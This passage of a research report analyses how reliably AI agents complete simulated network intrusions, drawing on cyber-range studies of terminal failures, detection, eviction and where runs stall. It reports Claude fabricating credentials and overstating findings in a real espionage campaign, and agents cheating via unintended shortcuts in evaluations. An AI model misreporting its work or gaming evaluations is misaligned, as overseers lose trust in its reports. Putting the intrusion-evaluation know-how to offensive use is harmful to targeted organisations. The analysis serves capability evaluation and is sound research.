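*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a 630-line harness for experiments of this kind. The paper names three destructive side effects that an agent must cope with: an attack can crash its target, exploring the network can trigger an intrusion detection system, and password attacks can lock accounts. The harness has a planner that keeps long-term notes and starts a new "executor" for each task. Discarding the old executor clears its confused reasoning and outdated observations. But it does not reset the network, so any crashed machine or locked account stays that way.

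Happe and Cito ran two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each. Every run took over at least one of the three domains, and each model took over all three in three of its five runs. The paper doesn't classify what stopped the other four runs, and its evaluation doesn't report how often the side effects it names occurred. But Happe and Cito have published logs of their runs, so another researcher could count the lockouts and crashes.

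*APT-Agent* (2026) gives a rare count of failures with a specific cause. Its agent attacked seven services ten times each. On one service it failed twice, both times because it opened a remote session on the target but could not connect to it. The agent lost its foothold, but the loss may have been recoverable, because the way in might still have worked. Two failures in ten runs on one service are too few to give a useful rate.

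The largest count of ended attempts comes from test equipment failures. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a commercial practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags. Eight runs ended with at most one flag because the connection dropped or a tool hung. The best run captured eight flags. If the evaluators had averaged all ten runs, the result would mostly have measured the connection's reliability.

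AISI handled a similar problem by leaving out the affected run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs on the hardened network Zero Energy, a count that excludes one run cut short by an infrastructure problem. That is reasonable for measuring what the model can do. But real attackers also lose connections, so a rate that excludes such runs is probably somewhat too high as a forecast of real intrusions.

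None of these studies reports how often a try or a step ends in terminal failure, and no other published study appears to. The values of t in the table above are therefore illustrative. The evidence shows that the categories are real and that agents survive many ordinary errors, but it isn't enough to determine whether t is nearer 1%, which gives a 59% ceiling, or 0.1%, which gives a 95% ceiling.

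### Detection does not always lead to eviction

An alert ends a run only if someone or something responds to it and the response removes the attacker. The chance that a try ends in eviction is therefore the chance of detection, times the chance of a response given detection, times the chance that the response works.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared the same networks with and without AI defenders. When one defending agent had administrative access to every machine, the attacker's total fell from six flags to zero on the six-machine network and from 20 of 30 to zero on a 30-machine one. The defenders mostly won by closing the network before the attacker had a foothold, so these results are weaker evidence for a high t than they seem. On the larger network, their firewall rules made every server unreachable, which would probably also stop much of a company's own work.

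Their results on a simulated enterprise network are more informative about detection. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker progressed about three times more slowly and compromised 45% fewer machines. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malware that Opus had left in place, but it did not replace compromised credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The defenders had a 30-minute head start and full knowledge of the network, so neither slow detection nor ignorance of the layout can explain alias2-mini's failure.

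*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes other ways a response can fall short. Its automated attacker, Lore, mostly took over the root account, which has full control of a machine. Deleting that account would have broken the machine, so the defenders could not fully remove Lore from the network. Blocking a machine's connections also stopped it from sending alerts, so the defending agent could not see what happened there. Simulated users also turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down.

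Some of these problems come from the design of the range. Real defenders can rebuild a machine from scratch, which would remove an attacker with root access. Defenders on a range that limits their responses therefore probably evict attackers less often than a capable security team would.

### How the design of a test sets t

The person who builds a cyber range decides the consequences of a mistake. AISI stated that its early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. A model therefore could not be evicted, and a noisy failed attempt only used up tokens. Crashes, lockouts and damaged data could still have ended a run, but the builder also controls much of that risk by choosing whether crashed services restart and whether accounts lock.

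The penalty for triggering an alert can greatly change an agent's end-to-end success rate, even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose that an agent has unlimited retries until it is evicted, and that 60% of its tries succeed without an alert, 10% fail and trigger an alert, and 30% fail quietly. If nobody responds to alerts, the agent gets through all 32 steps. If one alert in a hundred leads to eviction, the end-to-end rate is 95%. The rate falls to 59% if one alert in ten leads to eviction, and to 0.7% if every alert does.

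Evaluators can't just apply such a penalty to old results, because an agent may behave differently when alerts are penalized. A model on one of AISI's early ranges had no reason to limit the alerts it caused. Treating each of those alerts as a possible eviction would probably overestimate t for a model that did have a reason to limit them. Measuring t requires new runs in which alerts have consequences.

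AISI has partly moved towards this. Zero Energy included automated endpoint protection, software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. But Help Net Security notes that it had no security operations centre, the team that monitors a network for attacks, and no human or AI responders. The software could make a try fail, but nobody would investigate the failure and remove the agent. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

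Resets also affect which mistakes end an attempt. When evaluators restore the network between runs, a terminal failure ends one run without affecting the next. This keeps the runs comparable and prevents a later agent from using an earlier one's progress, which RAND saw an agent do. But if an evaluator restores a crashed machine during a run and lets the agent continue, a terminal error becomes recoverable, and the result is weak evidence about an intrusion in which nobody would restore the machine for the attacker. A published success rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which resets took place.

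### Attackers who can choose another target

A terminal failure ends one attempt on one network, and an attacker with many similar targets can move to the next.

The ceiling formula can show the cost of moving on. Each try has a chance t of ending the run, so the average number of tries in a run, multiplied by t, equals the chance that the run ends in a terminal failure. If S is the end-to-end rate with unlimited retries, the average number of tries per successful intrusion is

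(1 − S) / (t × S)

For the 32-step intrusion with a 60% success rate per try, an agent that never makes a terminal error needs about 53 tries per success. At t = 1%, it needs about 70, counting the tries it wastes on networks where it fails. Terminal errors at this rate reduce the chance of breaking into any one network by 41 percentage points, but increase the number of tries per success by only about a third. They become a serious obstacle to this attacker only at higher rates, with each success taking about 240 tries at t = 5% and nearly 1,400 at t = 10%.

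This calculation makes moving on look too easy. It assumes that all targets are equally vulnerable and that the attacker starts with access to each one, as the agent does on The Last Ones. An attacker who abandons a real network gives up whatever access they had gained. Detection on one network can also affect the next, because defenders who share what they learned can recognise the same tools elsewhere. Hutchins and colleagues relied on this reuse of tools in their kill chain argument.

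An attacker with a single target may get more chances too. Accounts unlock, crashed services restart, and blocked intruders can return, as those in Hutchins and colleagues' example campaign did. A failure that ends one run may only delay a campaign, so using a value of t measured in single runs could underestimate a patient attacker's chance of success.

Failed intrusions can also do harm. A run that ends by crashing a hospital's server or locking its staff out of their accounts has failed for the attacker, but the hospital still has an outage. Murray and colleagues' formula multiplies the number of successful attacks by the loss per success, so it leaves out this damage unless the modeller adds a separate term.

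## Where in the attack do agents get stuck?

An agent can stall while it still has access and budget because it works on the wrong task, gets a command wrong or repeats an attempt that cannot succeed. Several research groups have read agents' trajectories to see where and why this happens. A single per-step success rate assumes that every step is about equally likely to stop a run. If a few steps stop most runs, the rate is too high for those steps and too low for the others.

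### Irrelevant tasks and badly executed ones

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines and ran existing agent systems on ten of them, mostly five times each. They checked the agents' commands against a correct attack, written by hand for each network, that listed the necessary tasks and a working command for each task. They first posted the work in January 2025 and later updated it with newer models.

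A command counted as irrelevant if its tool and target machine appeared nowhere in the reference attack and it was checked by hand not to belong to another valid route. A relevant command counted as badly executed if it had wrong parameters or a syntax error. This coding was slow, so it covered in detail only the best system, on the two networks where it did best. That system gave a model direct access to a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. With Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant, and it executed 6% to 41% badly.

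The independence product includes only the steps an attack needs, so irrelevant commands don't count as failed steps and affect the product only by using up the token budget. If 90% of an agent's commands are irrelevant, it issues ten commands for every one that could advance the attack.

The percentage of badly executed commands is harder to turn into a per-step rate because Singer and colleagues define it in two ways. Their text gives it as a share of the relevant commands, which would mean that the agent executed 59% to 94% of those correctly. A figure caption gives it as a share of all commands. In that case, a model with 47% irrelevant and 41% badly executed commands would have got only 12% of all its commands right, which is less than a quarter of the relevant ones.

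A mistake can also hide later difficulties. An agent that fails to enter one machine never reaches the steps beyond it, so its log has no evidence about those steps.

Singer and colleagues then built a system, also called Incalmo, in which the language model only plans. It chooses among five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry out the task. With Sonnet 4, this system reached at least one key machine or data store on 37 of 40 networks, while the command-line agent did so on 3. A network counted as a success if any of five runs got that far. When models instead had to choose among 19 smaller actions, all ten models tested failed on all ten test networks.

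The old system therefore struggled mainly to carry out tasks and keep track of them. The comparison favors the new system, though, because its programs had a library of known attacks and the networks contained only known flaws. In a smaller test on three networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three when it did all five kinds of task itself, but succeeded on all three when it did only the lateral movement and programs did the rest. This result is consistent with compounding weaknesses, but a limit of ten exchanges per task may have contributed.

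Incalmo's three remaining failures shared a cause. Those networks required scans from both outside and inside, and the planning model did not seem to account for the fact that a scan can give different results from a different position.

The 2025 percentages are a poor guide to current models, though the distinction between irrelevant and badly executed commands is still useful. GPT-6 Astra has since completed every counted run on AISI's hardened network, and ordinary practice targets no longer produce many failures to study. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older agent for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) with a modern autonomous one. The modern agent succeeded in every included trial on the benchmark targets, so the failure analysis covers only the older one. That agent repeated itself, lost track of earlier findings and misread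 output. In one run it mistook a decoy for a password and spent about ten rounds on a guessing attack.

### Failures that better tools can fix

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) classified 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five agent systems. They had tested the systems with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Two researchers classified the failures independently, developing the categories as they read, and settled disagreements by discussion.

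| Main cause of failure | Share of failed runs | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% | Tooling |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | Tooling |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% | Planning |
| Committing too early to one route | 16% | Planning |
| Exploring without ever acting on the results | 12% | Planning |
| Completing stages but failing to connect them | 12% | Planning |

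In a tooling failure, the agent chose a sound approach but could not carry it out. In a planning failure, the agent's earlier commands showed that it had the tools and knowledge it needed, but it lost track of what to do next. *MazeRunner* (2026) uses similar categories but adds premature abandonment, in which an agent finds a workable route and then gives up on it. Telling agents to change course sooner would make that failure more common.

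The share of failures that better tooling can fix depends on the length of the task. On a set of 104 web security problems that typically take one to three steps, better tooling resolved 68% of failures. On Game of Active Directory, the practice network from Happe and Cito's studies, a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, and 79% of failures persisted regardless of the tooling.

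A constant per-step rate cannot produce this change. Suppose that at each step an agent fails through poor tooling with probability a and through poor planning with probability b. The first failure is then a planning failure with probability

b / (a + b)

however many steps the task has. A longer task would have more failures but the same mix. In the data, there was about one planning failure for every two tooling failures on the short tasks and nearly four for every one on the long tasks, an eightfold change. Planning must therefore become harder relative to execution, either as an attack goes on or because company networks demand more of it than web problems do. The two benchmarks differ in both respects, so the comparison cannot separate the explanations.

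The 68% is best read as the share of failures whose immediate cause was tooling, because better tooling has fixed a much smaller share. When Deng and colleagues gave one agent system the missing tool documentation, its success rate on the web problems rose from 27% to 38%, which eliminated 15% of its failures. Eliminating 68% of them would have raised the rate to 77%. A fuller set of tools raised another agent's rate from 54% to 68%, eliminating 30% of its failures. Some tools may still have been missing. It is also likely that runs freed from one problem often ran into another, which the data would not show because each run is labeled only with the cause that stopped it.

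On the practice network, adding the tools left the agent at two of five machines. Adding a planner that estimates the difficulty of each route raised this to three, and adding a separate memory for findings raised it to four. The older systems usually gained a foothold and then stalled at lateral movement. On the 13 practice machines of another benchmark, one older system followed a route for an average of 12.4 steps before changing course and made 0.4 successful changes of course per machine. The new system averaged 5.1 steps and made 2.6 successful changes per machine.

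Deng and colleagues conclude that agents fail at planning because they cannot judge how hard a task is while they are doing it, and that this cause is "largely invariant to the underlying LLM". Later evidence makes this doubtful. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the harness Cochise took over one or two of the five machines with each of the four models. With Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, the 2026 version of Cochise took over all three domains of the same practice network in six of ten runs. The harness had changed too, but it still left most of the planning to the model. Newer agents therefore overcame at least part of the difficulty that earlier agents had with lateral movement on this network, without a special planner.

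### Repetition and adaptation

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis on whether an agent adapts after a failure or repeats itself. An agent adapts if it revises the assumption behind the failed attempt, establishes a missing prerequisite, gathers evidence that could decide between explanations, or adopts a substantially different strategy. It repeats itself if it keeps the failed assumption and changes only the syntax, tool, protocol or machine name. In one recurring case, an agent assumed that a credential for one account would work for another and tried it with several tools.

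When an agent repeats the same ideas, the number of commands it runs overstates how many real retries it gets. Suppose each new idea has a 40% chance of being right. Twelve tries would succeed at least once 99.8% of the time if each used a different, independent idea, but at most 64% of the time if they used only two ideas.

Lohrasbi and colleagues studied two scenarios on a simulated network without defenders. One starts at an ordinary workstation and has nine subtasks, and the other starts with control of an intermediate server and has ten. They tested six models, with incomplete coverage, and compared three kinds of scaffolding. In the first, a human expert supplied the subtasks and the criteria for completing them. In the second, the model wrote its own list of subtasks from a high-level objective. In the third, the model worked out its objectives as it explored.

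Five language models then read each selected run in full and judged what mainly limited its progress. The table covers the four tested models with the most complete results. Its counts include all five judgments of each run, so 20 judgments come from only four runs.

| Who supplied the subtasks | Scenario 1: usual diagnosis | Scenario 1: no real adaptation | Scenario 2: usual diagnosis | Scenario 2: no real adaptation |
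|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Execution | 5 of 20 | Planning | 20 of 20 |
| Model, in advance | Planning | 15 of 20 | Execution | 20 of 20 |
| Model, as it explored | Planning | 20 of 20 | Planning | 12 of 15 |

In the first scenario, the expert's list left agents with much less planning to do, and their remaining problems were mostly with commands. In the second, agents with an expert's list still based their plans on credentials and permissions they had not checked. A list of subtasks sets out what to achieve but does not make an agent notice that a prerequisite is missing. Agents can adapt, though. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up on one way of obtaining credentials, switched to another and completed the objective.

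These counts could miss steps that stop most ordinary runs, because Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the run that made the most progress for each combination of model, scenario and scaffolding. If a model gets past a step in 30% of its runs, the best of five runs would get past it 83% of the time. A step that stops even the best run is probably a serious obstacle. With an expert's list, no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks in the second scenario.

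The method for locating the difficult subtasks has a blind spot. Where the expert had supplied the subtasks, Lohrasbi and colleagues compared the models on each one and calculated

B = [z(tokens)]₊ + [z(attempts)]₊ + [z(time)]₊

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a model exceeds the average of all models on that subtask, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. High scores clustered in tasks involving credentials and lateral movement. But the score only shows where a model struggles more than the others, so it would miss a bottleneck they all share. For example, if every model needed 50 attempts at the same subtask, every model would score zero there.

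The diagnoses also depend on models' judgments. At least four of the five judges agreed on 12 of the 23 runs behind the table, and no human checked whether they were right. A provider's safety filter blocked one judge from reading a further run, which Lohrasbi and colleagues left out. The judges' agreement is some evidence that the categories are usable, but models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

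Happe and Cito found a related pattern when they asked professional penetration testers to look for successful attacks in their agents' logs. The testers found that agents often came close but failed because of small variations in the attack and its target. A test that records only success or failure scores such a run the same as one that never found the right idea, although one more try would help the first run far more.

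### Steps that only seem to have worked

One source of hidden mistakes is an agent's false belief that a step has worked.

The agents that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied used the same model as planner and validator. The validator read the result of each action and decided whether to continue, retry or stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the validator's explanations on a scale from 0 to 1, in 19 runs for verdicts of success and 18 for verdicts of failure. The explanations scored higher for caution when the validator declared a failure (0.92) than when it declared a success (0.70). Evidence also supported the failure verdicts better (0.90 against 0.81).

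Those scores come from one model without human labels, and they measure how well the explanations were hedged, not how often the validator was wrong. The judges who read the full runs did describe validator mistakes. Validators accepted the creation of a file or process as proof that a program was working, and let agents proceed with unverified accounts. In 124 of 145 judgments, the judges said the validator or the surrounding software had contributed to the trouble.

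A false success also makes the bottleneck appear in the wrong place. Suppose an agent obtains working credentials in 80 of 100 runs but records success in all 100. The next step needs those credentials and works in 90% of the runs that have them, so 72 runs complete it. The log shows success rates of 100% and 72%, but the true rates are 80% and 90%. A developer relying on the log would try to improve the second step, although the first fails more often.

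The two logged rates still multiply to the correct 72%, because the error in the second cancels the error in the first. But if an evaluator multiplies the logged 100% for the first step by a standalone rate of 90% for the second, the result is 90%, which is 18 percentage points too high.

Agents have reported false successes in a real campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, for example by claiming credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery.

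The report, which comes from the model's developer, doesn't say how often this happened. It does say that the attackers had to validate the model's claims, and that people reviewed its findings before the model moved from reconnaissance to exploitation, used stolen credentials or copied data out. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human review took two to ten minutes. A brief check like this can stop a false success from affecting later steps. Fully autonomous tests on a cyber range could therefore underestimate what the same model can do under light supervision.

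Agents can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a step that has worked. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a practice web shop with five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 225 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the agent received the shop's true responses. In the other, a program between the shop and the agent changed selected responses to hide a real flaw after the shop had processed the request. The flaw was still there, and the agent still had a way to confirm it.

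A finding counted as supported only if the agent obtained the evidence, the agent reported the flaw, and its trajectory backed up the report. Model judges assessed the reports, and a human expert checked all 450.

| What the altered responses hid | How often the program altered them | Supported findings with true responses | Supported findings with altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in login or search | Every matching request | 44.0% | 0% |
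| Access to another customer's basket | First two matching requests | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Sensitive data in a login token | Once | 84.0% | 58.7% |

The agents kept many of their findings when the deception was temporary, because a later request could return accurate information. When the deception was permanent, none of the five models produced any supported findings. The agents kept trying, and the median run took 14 more actions than its paired run, including nine more repetitions. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a different kind of test, but none of those runs obtained the evidence. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help either. Changing approach therefore does not guarantee recovery, although a higher limit on actions might have changed the result.

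The models were better at avoiding false claims of success. In the test with the login token, 48 pairs had a supported finding with true responses and a known outcome with altered ones. With altered responses, the agent still reported the finding in 38 pairs, had the evidence but left it out of the report in one, and ended without resolving the question in nine. It made no unsupported claims in any of them. The test used one practice website, and reporting a flaw is simpler than keeping track of a whole network, so the result doesn't show that newer models have stopped overstating success in long intrusions.

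Standalone tests can miss both mistakes because the evaluator decides whether each step worked, whereas in a full run the agent has to decide for itself.

### Even failure rates or bottlenecks

An old test shows that an agent's success rate can vary widely from step to step. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4o agent on 11 tasks built around real software flaws. The table follows the tasks through four stages. The last column shows how many tasks would remain if the agent succeeded about 55% of the time at every stage, the constant rate that gives the same final result.

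| Stage | Tasks remaining | Conditional rate | Tasks remaining at an equal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target | 11 | 100% | 6.0 |
| Identify what it runs | 6 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Choose the right attack | 5 | 83% | 1.8 |
| Carry it out and obtain the protected file | 1 | 20% | 1.0 |

Eleven tasks is a small sample, but an agent with a 55% success rate at every stage would get all 11 past the first stage only about once in 700 tests. When a person broke the work into subtasks and corrected the agent along the way, it completed the first three stages on all 11 tasks and finished eight. GPT-4o and these success rates are long out of date, but later studies also found uneven success across stages. Deng and colleagues, for example, saw agents stall at lateral movement.

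Where agents get stuck depends on the combination of agent, scaffold and network, so an evaluator cannot assume that the bottleneck will be in the same place on the next range. In Jiang and colleagues' three-machine networks, the first machine stopped a larger share of runs than the later ones did. On Game of Active Directory, the older agents usually got a foothold and then stalled. Lohrasbi and colleagues found that the kind of difficulty changed with the scaffolding and the scenario, even for the same models.

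The evidence for clustering is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Deng and colleagues combined many targets and several models, and Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the best runs. To measure a bottleneck, an evaluator would need the conditional rate at each step for one agent that attempts one network many times, which neither study provides.

Even so, the pattern matters because a single per-step rate can mispredict success on longer intrusions. Suppose an intrusion has ten steps, and an agent completes nine of them 99% of the time each and the tenth 40% of the time. Its end-to-end success rate is 37%, the same as if it completed every step 90.4% of the time. If the intrusion had ten more steps at 99%, the agent would succeed 33% of the time, but the 90.4% rate would predict 13%. That prediction would be right if the extra steps included a second bottleneck like the first.

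Testing only some of the steps can also overestimate the agent's success rate. An evaluator who tests three of the ten at random has a 70% chance of missing the difficult one. If that happens, they would measure 99% on each tested step and predict a 90% success rate for the whole intrusion, about two and a half times the true rate.

An average also doesn't show how suddenly an agent can improve. Removing every error from the nine reliable steps would raise the end-to-end rate from 37% to only 40%, while raising the difficult step's success rate from 40% to 80% would double the end-to-end rate to 73%.

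## What do full runs on cyber ranges show?

Evaluators can measure the end-to-end success rate directly by having an agent attempt a whole intrusion. Where unfinished runs stop also helps show whether failures are spread evenly along an attack or concentrated at a few steps. The fullest public record comes from three ranges that AISI built: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

### How much ten runs can establish

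The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. McFadyen and colleagues say its objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, and its 32 steps fall into nine milestones.

AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had finished 3 of 10 runs, and in May that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had finished 6 of 10. The table lists these results with others from the three ranges. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the span of true success rates that are plausible given the result.

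| Model | Range | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
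| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The interval for 3 of 10 is so wide because agents with very different true success rates could produce that result. An agent with a true rate of 7% would have about a 3% chance of finishing three or more of ten runs, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would have about a 3% chance of finishing three or fewer. The interval ends near these two rates because the result would be too surprising at rates outside them.

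The increase from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 completed runs is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished nine of their twenty runs between them, the newer one would have finished six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. AISI has other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, including its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

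The first checkpoint averaged 22 steps, so its ten runs completed about 220 steps and failed at seven, for about 227 attempts. If every step were equally hard, the failure rate would be 7 in 227, or 3.1%, and the end-to-end success rate would be 37%. Counting steps instead of runs only narrows the interval for that success rate to about 12% to 67%, because the precision depends mostly on the number of failures, and there were only seven.

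More runs would help. Thirty completions in 100 runs would give an interval of 21% to 40%. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 at advertised prices, so 100 runs of that model would cost about $8,500. That is not much for a figure that other researchers put into estimates of national harm. (Anterola and colleagues used the 6 of 10 in this way, which is where the sevenfold gap between their two estimates came from.)

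The interval reflects only chance variation between runs on one network, so even a thousand runs there would not show how the agent would do on a different one. The Last Ones counts as a single data point for estimating what share of similar networks an agent can break into.

### Where the unfinished runs stopped

A constant hazard makes a prediction about the unfinished runs as well as about the finishing rate, and the April result is detailed enough to test it. If 30% of runs complete all 32 steps and every step is equally hard, the rate per step is 0.30^(1/32), or 96.3%. A run completes at least k steps with probability p^k, so the average number of steps completed is

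p + p² + … + p³² = p × (1 − p³²) / (1 − p) = 18.3

The 30% of runs that finish contribute 9.6 steps to that average (0.3 × 32). The other 70% must contribute the remaining 8.7, so an unfinished run should complete 12.4 steps on average (8.7 / 0.7). The same calculation with the reported average of 22 gives the last row of the table.

| | Constant hazard | Reported in April |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that finish | 30% (set to match) | 30% |
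| Average steps, all runs | 18.3 | 22 |
| Average steps, unfinished runs | 12.4 | 17.7 |

The unfinished runs got about five steps further than a constant hazard predicts, and assuming a lower hazard cannot explain the whole difference. With any constant hazard, a run is more likely to stop at a given step than at the next one, because fewer runs reach the later step. Unfinished runs on a 32-step range should therefore average fewer than 15.5 completed steps, but these averaged more than 17.

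A falling hazard fits even worse. Hamilton's curve for METR's tasks, with the shape parameter of about 0.6 that Ord reported, would put more failures near the start. Applied to 32 steps with 30% of runs finishing, it predicts an average of about 15.5 steps overall and 8.4 for the unfinished runs. The April result instead suggests a hazard that rises along the attack or jumps at some late step. A single bottleneck would be enough to explain it. If seven runs had stopped after step 18 and the other three had finished, the average would be 22.2 steps.

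Chance could still explain it. If the true rate were 96.3% at every step, the average of seven unfinished runs would get this far about 6% of the time. The reported 22 is rounded, so the probability could be anywhere from 4% to 9%, depending on whether the real average was nearer 21.5 or 22.5. Most statisticians would call this suggestive and ask for more runs.

Results for two other models on the same range suggest the same thing. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Under a constant hazard that produced that average, 22% of runs would finish, and the chance of no completions in ten runs would be only about 9%. GPT-5.5 averaged around 22 steps at 100 million tokens, according to a chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and AISI later reported that it completed 3 runs in 10. These results almost exactly match Mythos Preview's,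 but the two figures come from separate reports and may not describe the same ten runs.

All three models attacked the same network, The Last Ones, so their results are not three independent confirmations. A feature of that network that makes failures come late would affect all three models, and several possible features have little to do with how agents fail.

The first is the size of the steps. The constant-hazard model treats all 32 as equal, but AISI chose where to divide the attack. If the early steps are small and numerous, an agent completes many of them before it meets anything difficult, and the average rises even if its hazard per hour of work is constant. Dividing the attack into its nine milestones instead would change where failures seem to occur, unless each milestone held the same number of steps.

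The token cap is another possible explanation. A run continues past failed attempts until the agent finishes or has used 100 million tokens, so the cap ends runs mostly late in the attack.

Some steps may also not depend on all the earlier ones, although AISI describes its ranges as sequential attack chains. If an agent can sometimes complete step 20 without step 17, the number of steps completed overstates how far it got along an unbroken chain. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A run that reaches the objective by an unintended shortcut raises the end-to-end rate but provides no evidence about the steps it skipped.

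The average number of steps completed is a poor measure of where runs fail. A list of the step at which each run stopped would show whether seven runs ended at the same step or at seven different ones, and these two cases call for different forecasts.

### Seven steps that were harder than thirty-two

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If the number of steps determined an attack's difficulty, Cooling Tower would have been by far the easier range.

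The first Mythos Preview checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower, although a success rate of 96.3% per step would predict completing its seven steps 77% of the time. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which implies 98.4% per step and predicts an 89% success rate on Cooling Tower. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true rate were 89%, three or fewer completions in ten attempts would happen about once in 76,000 such tests. If the rate on The Last Ones were 26%, the lowest plausible value, the predicted rate on Cooling Tower would be 75%, and three or fewer completions would happen about once in 260 tests.

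Completing all seven steps of Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts implies a success rate of 84% per step. The model's failure rate per step was therefore 16% on Cooling Tower, ten times its 1.6% on The Last Ones, even though the evaluator and the month were the same. The per-step rate did not transfer between the ranges because a step on one is a different amount of work from a step on the other.

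Another reading is that one of the seven steps was much harder than the rest. If the model completed each of the other six 98.4% of the time, a 33% success rate on the hard step would bring the overall completion rate down to 30%. A success rate of 84% on every step would give about the same overall rate, so completions alone are not enough to tell which happened.

AISI's account of the first checkpoint points to a bottleneck. The model got stuck in the IT part of the range, the conventional computer network that an attacker must cross before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The zero completions reflected a failure in one part of the IT network and didn't measure the model's ability on the industrial steps. Entering "0%" for industrial attacks in a risk model would have put the failure in the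 wrong phase.

The newer checkpoint's three completions show that it could do the industrial steps at least sometimes. A standalone test would be needed to find out whether the first checkpoint could also have done them if it had started past the obstacle.

A similar obstacle seems to exist on The Last Ones for weaker models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI had tested. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. These are averages, so individual runs may have stopped earlier or later. Still, it is hard to describe an agent that is the most token-efficient over the first seven steps and later falls behind with a single per-step success rate. AISI notes that it is not possible to tell from trajectories alone whether such a stall comes from too little skill at a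 particular step or from an inability to sustain a long plan.

The prediction also fails when length is measured in human hours. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours. If the newer checkpoint's hazard per human hour were constant, its 60% success rate on the range would imply at most an 82% success rate on any task longer than eight hours. AISI's collection of separate cyber tasks includes six that take roughly eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens for each. At an 82% success rate, even one attempt at each task would produce six successes only 29% of the time.

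The 60% is uncertain, which weakens that comparison. If the true rate on the range were 88%, the top of its interval, six single attempts would all succeed 73% of the time, though repeated attempts would lower that figure. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if joining steps creates difficulties that separate tasks lack, such as keeping track of which credentials work where. AISI says its separate tasks are too short to determine how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones.

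### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and endpoint protection. The agent's goal was administrative control of the research section.

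Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 of its uninterrupted runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol finished none. If AISI had counted GPT-6 Astra's one interrupted run as a failure, the model would have finished 11 of 12, with an interval from 62% to nearly 100%, so excluding that run makes little difference.

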